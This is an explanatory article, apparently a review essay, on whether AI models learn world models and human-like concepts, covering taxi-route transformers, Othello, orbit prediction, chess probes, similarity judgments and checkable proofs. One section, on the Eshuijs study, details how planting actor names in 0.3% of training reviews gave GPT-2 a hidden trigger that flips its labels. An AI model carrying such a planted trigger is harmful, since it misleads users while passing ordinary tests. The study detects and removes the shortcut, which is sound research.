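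All three models predicted a legal turn almost every time. The model trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game like Connect Four played on a grid 1,000 rows high until every column is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

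They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The random-walk model treated such routes alike in only about half of cases, and the other models in at most 10%. The random-walk model was almost perfect at distinguishing routes that end in different situations.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They generated routes between 6,400 pairs of places and used software to add a street wherever a route included a turn that doesn't exist. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at the model's error rate and mapped those routes too. This second map was much closer to the real one, so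 they concluded that random mistakes alone did not explain the model's errors.

Detours also caused failures. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-path model's moves with other legal ones, only 8% of its routes remained valid. All of the random-walk model's routes remained valid in the same test, but only 51% did when the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move it rated least likely.

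### The map inside the model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) came to a very different conclusion about the random-walk model. They analysed the weights that Vafa and colleagues had released, including those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind the strange map, so the disagreement can't come from a difference in training.

To find a direction representing each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activity over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the model's average activity everywhere. On new journeys, 99.6% of intersections were correctly identified by their directions on at least nine visits out of ten.

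The researchers had to know the real map to make these averages, so accurate readings alone don't show that the model uses a map. They tested whether it does by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at a corner just south of its destination, so the right move is north. They subtracted the direction for that corner and added the direction for a corner just west of the destination, where the right move is east. In 93% of 200 such tests, the model chose the right move for the new corner. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8% of cases with directions for random corners.

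The model also represents how intersections connect. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection and gave the model a legal move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most in 77% of nearly 9,000 tests. Another part of the model's activity indicates which way the destination lies. Without it, the model reached 23% of distant destinations instead of 94%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. The model's knowledge of the streets is therefore partly separate from its ability to head for a destination.

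The model's routes imply impossible streets because it represents thousands of intersections with overlapping directions, so activity for one partly activates others. When the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. Often the model still chooses a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. It can also recover by using its record of recent positions.

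The signal was weakest in situations that training had rarely covered. The places in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In 5% of the test situations, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, and these situations accounted for 57% of the failures. The earlier control had spread errors at random, so it couldn't rule out that the model had a good map but failed to track its position in particular circumstances.

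The longer-sequence test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that failed it, and in every pair the model's activity correctly identified the shared corner. The problems arose later, as the continuations moved into unfamiliar situations. With the same two routes, the pass rate was 98% when the destination was nearby and 17% when it was more than 60 moves away.

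To test their explanation, the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position after each move. The share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with severe detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the score on the longer-sequence test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains show that losing track of position causes many of the errors. Many errors remained, which may have other causes or may remain because adding the same signal after every move is an imperfect repair.

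The reanalysis doesn't rescue the other two models:

| Routes used in training | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identified reliably from activity | Next intersections identified from activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99.6% | 89% |

The detour figures come from Vafa and colleagues and the others from Beckmann and colleagues. The models that coped badly with detours also had poor internal maps, so the behavioural and internal evidence agree here. The shortest-path model had a working compass, and a separately trained probe could read its position with 92% accuracy. But changing the activity along the probe's directions moved the taxi in only about a fifth of teleportation tests. This means much of the information the probe could read was not in a form that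 steered the model.

The taxi study found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on the longer-sequence tests. One trained on championship games failed most of them, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Championship games and shortest paths cover fewer situations, so a network can predict them well without learning the whole board or map.

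Vafa and colleagues showed that the random-walk model's routes can't be used as a map and that the model is unreliable in unusual conditions. Their results don't rule out that the model has an accurate map, and the interventions are strong evidence that it does. People may not have coherent maps themselves. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, although it is east of Reno, apparently because they reason from the positions of California and Nevada.

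### Testing what a model learns next

People can also use their picture of the world on tasks they have not practised. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits with a gravitational force, which also accounts for falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has taken a step like Newton's.

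Their method, the inductive bias probe, doesn't read the model's activity as an ordinary probe does. It examines how the model generalises from a few examples of a new task. For Othello it works like this:

1. Choose the states that a good world model should distinguish, in this case board positions.
2. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
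3. Fine-tune a copy of the model, that is, train it a little further, on 100 labelled lists.
4. Have it predict the labels of other lists.
5. Repeat this with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

There is no right label for a board that the model hasn't seen in fine-tuning. But if the model generalises from boards, it should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and it should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Two scores measure this:

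R = E[same(m<sub>D</sub>(x), m<sub>D</sub>(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D = 1 − E[same(m<sub>D</sub>(x), m<sub>D</sub>(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here φ(x) is the board that list x leads to, and m<sub>D</sub>(x) is the label predicted after fine-tuning on dataset D. The function "same" is 1 if two labels match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs and datasets. The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every list the label 1 gets a perfect R score but a D score of 0.

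An Othello transformer scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board, and the models often produced wrong boards that still allowed exactly the right moves. In the taxi model, intersections with the same legal turns likewise have similar directions, but they remain distinct enough to identify. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model lacks the finer picture.

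### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

The researchers in the orbit study trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems it had not seen. They then applied a version of the probe that used 100 small tasks, each based on a simple function of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. After fine-tuning, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

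They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r²

When the researchers gave the model the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest badly. They repeated the test with thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. One sample gave

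F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them close to Newton's. A simple method that worked from the true positions, velocities and masses led to the correct law every time, so the examples contained enough information for a learner that started from the right quantities.

Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on separate heuristics instead of one law. But the formulas are weak evidence of what those heuristics are. The software returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law, so the cosines may only describe the errors of a badly fine-tuned model. Part of the task was also impossible to learn from orbits alone. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much more massive sun, so the mass is hard to infer from the path. The researchers reduced this problem by including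 two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, and by scaling the forces within each orbit in the solar-system test.

A more general objection is that fine-tuning on a few examples shows what a model readily reuses, and the model may represent more than that. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way most easily fits the examples, which may bypass a representation the model uses for its original task. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's D was 0.36, and with 500 it was 0.85, while R fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

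In the same study, an untrained transformer, with random weights, scored about the same as the trained one on R and better on D, at 0.84. But when the researchers trained both to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained network had learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect, which is another reason for caution. Across the different types of network, however, those that did better on a combination of the two scores tended to learn such tasks better.

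In a small test, general-purpose language models also made mostly poor predictions. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces. But the prompt labelled the forces only as "outcomes", so even a model that had learned Newton's law had to infer that it applied. These models date from 2025, and newer ones might make that inference.

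### Kepler's picture or Newton's

An accurate orbit predictor may not need forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first examined the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues released. That model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treats each bin as a separate token, so before training it has no information about which bins are close together. A linear probe could recover only a rough order from the learned tokens, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without accurate distances can't compute gravity. This explanation is incomplete, because the model's predictions were very precise, so it must have had accurate positions in some form, perhaps a non-linear one.

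They then trained small transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. With two positions, a model has to work out how the planet's motion is changing. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A planet that moves from 10 to 12 along a line in one time step will reach 14 in the next if nothing pulls on it, and a point short of 14 if the sun pulls it back. The gravitational force causes this acceleration. In the model with two positions, a linear probe accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force.

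With 100 positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue it. Probes of this model accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's measurements but only about 90% of the variation in the force. It also made better long-range predictions than the model that represented force, because fitting many points reduces the effect of an error in any one point.

This evidence comes from probes of networks that were smaller and simpler than the original one, and no interventions tested whether the models use either set of quantities. If the evidence is right, the model with 100 positions has a picture that differs from Newton's but is correct for this task. Kepler's picture is also a human one, though most people have neither his nor Newton's, and people can catch a ball without calculating forces. Michael McCloskey and colleagues reported in 1980 that many students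 expected a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, which contradicts Newton's laws. Failing to use Newton's law therefore distinguishes a model from a physicist more clearly than from people in general.

### Chess concepts that fade

In chess, researchers can compare a network's activity with concepts that players teach one another. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. The team trained probes to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

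Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network starts with human concepts and shifts towards "alien" ones that win games. Their results also fit a less dramatic explanation. Early layers are close to the description of the board, so a probe may be able to work out a concept from them even if the network never uses it. Later layers have to produce a move, and may no longer need a separate record of the reasons for it. A person who has decided to move a knight to an outpost might likewise stop thinking about outposts. The study didn't compare the network with an untrained one or change the network's activity to see whether its moves changed, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

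The researchers also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. When they trained probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, the best type of probe lost 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the concept. The network also plays much worse in Chess960. They take this as a sign that it memorised patterns instead of learning general concepts, but the probes could also have lost accuracy because they had learned cues specific to standard positions. The researchers had only 240 annotated Chess960 positions, so training new probes on the variant alone wasn't a strong check. Their most flexible probe, which received the most information, was usually the least accurate, which suggests that even the larger set of standard positions was small for training probes.

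Later layers of a chess network can contain human-like steps that probes for strategic concepts would miss. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied another transformer, the one in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They found that it represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Human players also choose a move by thinking about the moves that will follow.

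## Do models organise concepts as people do when their judgments agree?

Researchers have to name a concept, such as a knight outpost, before they can look for it inside a chess network. With everyday concepts, they can instead compare how similar a person and a model treat things as being across a whole set of things. Two systems may agree that a penguin is a bird but still organise animals differently, for example if one treats penguins as similar to robins and the other treats them as similar to seals.

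### Three objects and three similarities

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which describes a way of analysing such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who thinks the suit and the car are the most similar pair picks the flamingo. Researchers can also ask for similarity ratings directly. Either way, they put the similarities in a matrix with a row and a column for each object, make a second matrix for the model, and correlate the two. This method, called representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience.

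Suppose that people and a model rated the three pairs like this, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Suit and car | 5 | 6 |
| Suit and flamingo | 3 | 2 |
| Car and flamingo | 1 | 4 |

Both would leave out the flamingo. But people's ratings differ from their average of 3 by 2, 0 and −2, while the model's differ from its average of 4 by 2, −2 and 0. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, divided by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

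r = (2 × 2 + 0 × −2 + −2 × 0) / √(8 × 8) = 0.5

The model puts the flamingo closer to the car, perhaps because both move, while people put it closer to the suit, perhaps because both can be colourful.

Repeating the question would not reveal much of this difference. In its simplest form, the usual formula for turning similarities (S) into choices is

p(flamingo) = e<sup>S(suit, car)</sup> / (e<sup>S(suit, car)</sup> + e<sup>S(suit, flamingo)</sup> + e<sup>S(car, flamingo)</sup>)

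This gives both people and the model an 87% chance of picking the flamingo. People would pick the car 12% of the time and the suit 2%, while the model would pick the car 2% of the time and the suit 12%. Because only these rarer choices differ, researchers need judgments of the flamingo alongside many other objects.

### Is 785 more like 685 or 791?

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. The first is numerical, and reflects the fact that people find 10 and 20 further apart than 910 and 920:

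d(x, y) = 1 − e<sup>−|log x − log y|</sup>

The first measure of the distance between two numbers equals 1 minus the smaller divided by the larger (the researchers add a tiny constant so that it also works for 0). The second treats the numbers as strings of characters and counts the fewest digit changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. By the first measure, 785 is much closer to 791 (0.008) than to 685 (0.127). By the second, 785 is closer to 685, which differs from it in one digit, than to 791, which differs in two.

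On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, string distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because the measures overlap, as numbers that share a first digit are often close in size. When the researchers wrote the numbers in the form int(785), which is how programmers mark a whole number, string distance added only about 8 percentage points to what numerical distance explained, down from 12.

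To test whether this mixture affects decisions, Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. Across thousands of such questions, GPT-4o chose the wrong tube 0.02% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 37% of the time. With five-digit numbers, these error rates rose to 0.4% and 47%.

The ratings predict these errors poorly. String distance alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet Llama chose the wrong tube 11% of the time. GPT-4o could evidently compare quantities correctly when the question required it. The rating question is ambiguous, and a person asked how similar 101 and 111 are might also wonder whether to consider how the numerals look. Marjieh and colleagues compared the models with formulas rather than with people's ratings of the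 same pairs, so their results don't show how much people mix string similarity with numerical similarity. The ratings also concern how models compare numbers, which need not involve the circles they use to add them.

### Which dimensions do models share with people?

The largest set of human odd-one-out judgments uses photographs of 1,854 objects from the THINGS collection. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, and about 12,000 people judged 4.7 million of them. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on the same triplets. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects.

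For people and for each model, the researchers then looked for the list of 66 numbers for each object that would best predict the choices. They calculated the similarity of two objects by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each place in the list is a dimension, and the researchers gave it a name, such as "animal-related", based on the objects that scored highest on it. They used 66 dimensions for the models because an earlier study had found 66 in people, so the equal number is not a finding.

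| | People | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted (guessing gives 33%) | 64% | 63% | 57% |
| Highest possible, given how much choices vary | 67% | 74% | 65% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | – | 42 | 31 |
| Dimensions needed per object for nearly full accuracy | 7–13 | 2–10 | 3–8 |

With a looser correlation threshold of 0.2, Du and colleagues counted 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, including ones for animals, food and technology. At a correlation of 0.2, one dimension accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things. The models had some narrower categories, such as vegetables, livestock and headwear. People can tell a vegetable from a cake, but they seem to have relied on a broader idea of food in these judgments.

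Some of this difference comes from the test. ChatGPT was given general descriptions, which often don't mention the colour of the object in the photograph. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for a particular colour.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) made a similar comparison with VGG-16, an older image classifier, and found the opposite imbalance. VGG-16 relied mostly on how objects look, while people gave more weight to what the objects are. The correlation between the two similarity matrices was 0.55, so each accounted for about 30% of the variation in the other. People and the network could also make the same choice using different dimensions.

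People therefore rely on appearance more than ChatGPT does and less than VGG-16 does, which fits what each model learned from. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for about 4,400 words. Models trained only on text matched people's ratings on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on features that depend on them. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of an image model that can identify hundreds of makes of car but may miss that a car and an aeroplane are both large metal vehicles. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us* describes how further training with a method called AligNet can build human categories of meaning into such models.

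Du and colleagues derived their dimensions from the models' answers, but a model's internal activity can arrange the same objects differently. For the open model Qwen2-VL, they made one matrix from its odd-one-out choices and another from the distances between its internal representations of the images. The choice matrix had a correlation of 0.70 with people's matrix, while the internal matrix had a correlation of 0.42. The model's two matrices had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. The internal representations came from the part of the model that processes images, so later parts may have rearranged the objects before the model answered. Human-like choices are therefore not enough to show that a model arranges concepts as people do throughout its processing.

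### Why is a robin a better bird than a penguin?

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consistently rate some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin, for instance, as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used 1,049 items in 34 categories from Rosch's studies and a similar study to examine more than 40 models whose internal activity they could read.

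The researchers first used software to sort each model's representations of the items into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' groups scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, so size was not decisive. The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of typicality. For most models the correlation was below 0.2.

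Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. Grouping things saves information but loses detail, and they measure the total cost as

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity measures, in bits, how much an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight animals, it is 0 bits if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they are in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is in its own group. Distortion measures how widely the items in a group are spread around its centre, and β sets how much weight distortion gets. Larger groups reduce complexity but usually increase distortion. The total of complexity and weighted distortion was lower for the models' groups than for the human categories, however many groups the researchers allowed. They conclude that models tend towards efficient compression, while people keep extra detail that helps them reason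 flexibly.

This comparison favours the models because the sorting software chooses groups to reduce distortion, whereas people have categories such as furniture and fruit for other reasons. Even a model that arranged concepts just as people do could therefore score better than they do. The typicality result is more informative, but it assumes that closeness to the category's name measures typicality. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that comparisons like this can change with the layer, the way software splits words into tokens and the way researchers represent the category. A model might also rate typicality more as people do if researchers asked it directly, just as Qwen2-VL's choices were more like people's than its internal distances were.

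### Are capable models converging on one arrangement?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one model learned from images and another from text, because both approach the same statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this representation too, whatever makes models converge should also make their representations more similar to brain activity.

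Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the original test on 1,024 images with captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the arrangements for 204 pairs of models. Some of their measures compare all the similarities at once. Others compare only neighbours, for example by counting how many of an image's ten nearest images have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. Unrelated models would overlap by about 1% by chance.

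Two problems can make large models look more alike than they are. Measures that use all the similarities tend to rise when models have longer lists of numbers, even if the lists are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and models with more layers have more chances of a good match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and recalculated the best match many times. They took the score that 95% of these shuffled results stayed below as a threshold, and counted only what exceeded it:

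corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

If the observed score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for instance, the corrected score is only 0.17.

The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and the best-known measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap between neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how far apart things are. Shani and colleagues' results look similar, since their models largely agreed with people on categories but much less on how close each member is to the centre of its category.

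The question is still open. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match over many layers can itself make the overall trend disappear, so models may be converging on distances after all. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the similarity, part of which could come from spurious correlations.

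Models could come to organise concepts like one another but differently from people. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, for example, both lacked the dimensions for particular colours that people have. Where models do resemble people, one reason may be that people wrote the texts and took the photographs the models learned from.

### Can the best-fitting model be the wrong one?

A model might have all the dimensions that people use but give them different weights. Researchers therefore often adjust a model's representations to fit human judgments before comparing them. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that such an adjustment substantially improved the match with people, even on images that the researchers had not used for fitting. The adjustment has the form

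S = (XW)(XW)<sup>T</sup>

where each row of X is the model's list of numbers for one image, W is a table of weights that stretches and mixes those numbers, and S contains the resulting similarities. A model with 1,000 numbers per image gets a million weights to adjust.

With so much freedom, the wrong model might fit as well as the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by replacing people with models, so that they knew the right answer:

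1. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments.
2. They used one fitted model to generate new choices, with as much random variation as people show.
3. They fitted all 20 original models to those choices from scratch.
4. They checked which one best predicted further choices.

If the method is sound, it should identify the model that generated the choices. With 4.2 million triplets to learn from, it did so less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, closer to the size of a typical experiment, it did so less than half the time, though guessing would have succeeded only 5% of the time. The mistakes were systematic. The method often picked one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, when another model had generated the choices. Giving every model the same number of weights did not help.

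With the full set of weights, several quite different models predicted people's choices about as well as disagreement among people allows. Using fewer weights, or none, made the right model easier to identify but all the models worse at predicting human choices. The models that the fitting changed most were among the hardest to identify. Sutter and colleagues met a similar problem when they matched networks to algorithms, because a flexible enough map can supply the structure it is supposed to find.

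The difficulty is greater in a real study, because whatever produces people's judgments is not among the candidate models. Avitan and Golan tested only vision models on one task, and their exact figures depend on which models were compared. They recommend choosing images on which the models disagree. The suit, the flamingo and the car would make a poor test of the two arrangements in the earlier example, since both lead to the same usual answer. A better triplet would combine the flamingo with something colourful and something that moves.

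### More accurate, with different mistakes

Comparing errors can reveal differences between models that are equally accurate. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people see separate parts as wholes. In the most informative task, the models had to identify objects from 80 filled silhouettes. Ten people had done the same task in an earlier study.

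The researchers measured whether a model and people failed on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers are both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

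Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the consistency found between people. Some models about as accurate as the top four had error patterns that were clearly less like people's.

A model that resembled people on one task often didn't on another. Among the models that only turn images into lists of numbers, DINOv2 was the closest to people at grouping marks by colour but only average at picking the odd object out. CLIP was the closest on that object task but unremarkable with colours. People also have trouble keeping more than about 6 to 12 colours apart, and no family of models showed that limit in its accuracy at counting groups of coloured dots.

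The ranking of the leading models is uncertain because it is based on only 80 silhouettes and ten people. The measure also records only whether each answer was right, so a person who mistakes a bear for a dog and a model that mistakes it for a car count as agreeing.

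## Does a different internal method matter if the answers are right?

Most of the vision models that Athreya and Malladi tested named more silhouettes correctly than people did, but the models failed on different pictures from people. Someone who only wants silhouettes named could reasonably choose the most accurate model and ignore this difference. Queloz and Beckmann call people who take this attitude to AI in general "indifferentists", and think that more people act on the view than defend it in print. The attitude is a sensible default, because we rarely know how other people reach their answers either. Passengers trust a pilot who has a licence and a good safety record without knowing how the pilot judges distance.

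### Answers that anyone can check

The results-only view works best when someone can check each answer without knowing how the model produced it. If a model answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, whether the model tried every divisor in turn, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or guessed.

Mathematical proofs can be checked in a similar way. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space whose points all stay within it. When a globe spins, its axis is such a part. Every linear operator has an invariant subspace if the points have a finite number of complex coordinates (at least two). Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this is also true in a Hilbert space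 with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still make sense. Claude proved that it is not, by constructing an operator that leaves no closed subspace invariant except the zero point and the whole space.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal research model at Anthropic found a proof on the invariant subspace problem on 14 November, after reading a related construction by OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. The company also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. People can therefore rely on the result without knowing which features were active in Claude.

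A human method would still have needed the check. In January 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer. A gap in the proof was found within days, and they withdrew the paper.

A computer can also check proofs that nobody could read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines of Lean.

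The checker still has to work. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem pass. People also have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, because no machine compares it with the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) covers both risks. The auditors rebuilt the proof on a repaired version of Lean, and three separate checkers accepted it. They also unpacked every definition in the statement and found that it describes the Hilbert-space problem. When they made the statement false by deleting the requirement that the subspaces be closed, the proof no longer passed.

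When a checker verifies a model's proof, people still rely on a method, but it is the checker's rather than the model's. Relying on the checker is better when it is simpler than the model and the same checker is used for every proof.

### When there is only a track record

Few answers can be checked this way. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets an unexpected diagnosis. The doctor can't verify it on the spot, so someone who holds the results-only view would point to the model's record instead, say 95% on a benchmark of medical cases.

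Queloz and Beckmann object that the doctor needs to know whether to trust the model's answer about this patient. The model's record on similar cases would help, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness. Its record on infections, for example, is relevant only if the patient has an infection. The doctor consulted the model because the cause was unknown, and so can't tell which cases are similar. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only something that persists inside the model from one case to the next can justify trust in a new case.

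This goes a little too far. Insurers and weather forecasters routinely use averages over mixed cases, and a 95% record is a reason to take the diagnosis seriously. But an average can hide a group of cases in which the model nearly always fails, and the doctor can't tell whether the patient belongs to that group.

### The actor's name in the film review

Such a group can arise when a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the usual cases but isn't what the task is about. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut while training GPT-2 to label short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name in about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, each with its original name and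 with each of the two planted names.

| Share labelled correctly | Actor from positive reviews | Original name | Actor from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative reviews | 33% | 70% | 87% |

If a company tested this model only on reviews in which each planted actor appeared with the usual kind of opinion, it would score 92%. With the two names swapped, it would score 44%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers put names in 1% of the training reviews instead, the model misclassified every review with the names swapped.

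The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads in late layers, which attended strongly to the planted names and pushed the output towards one label. To test this, they took positive reviews with a neutral name and copied in the activity that the "negative" actor's name produces along this route. This lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for the actual name, so the route explains a little over half of the effect. In one set of tests, switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on the original reviews.

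Queloz and Beckmann cite this study as a case of a model that succeeds by using a shortcut, but the figures support a slightly different reading. The model labelled 77% of the original reviews correctly, and the planted names can't explain that, because those reviews had other names in them. The model seems to have learned a fairly good way of judging reviews, along with a shortcut that could override it.

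Knowing a model's method narrows down which cues to test. A defender of the results-only view could reply that anyone can swap names and compare the outputs without looking inside the model. But they would first have to suspect the names, and it is hard to think of every cue that might need swapping. Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into a tool that scores each word by its effect through such heads. On reviews without planted names, it picked out ratings such as "4/10". A person would use a rating too, and relying on one instead of reading the rest is a fault only where the rating can differ from the reviewer's opinion.

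### A sound method that no person would use

Even if a model's method matters, it doesn't have to be the human one. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that people should ask whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" instead of "human-like", since a process can be fundamentally different without being worse. They still expect such reasoning to be brittle, because models lack grounding in experience and common sense.

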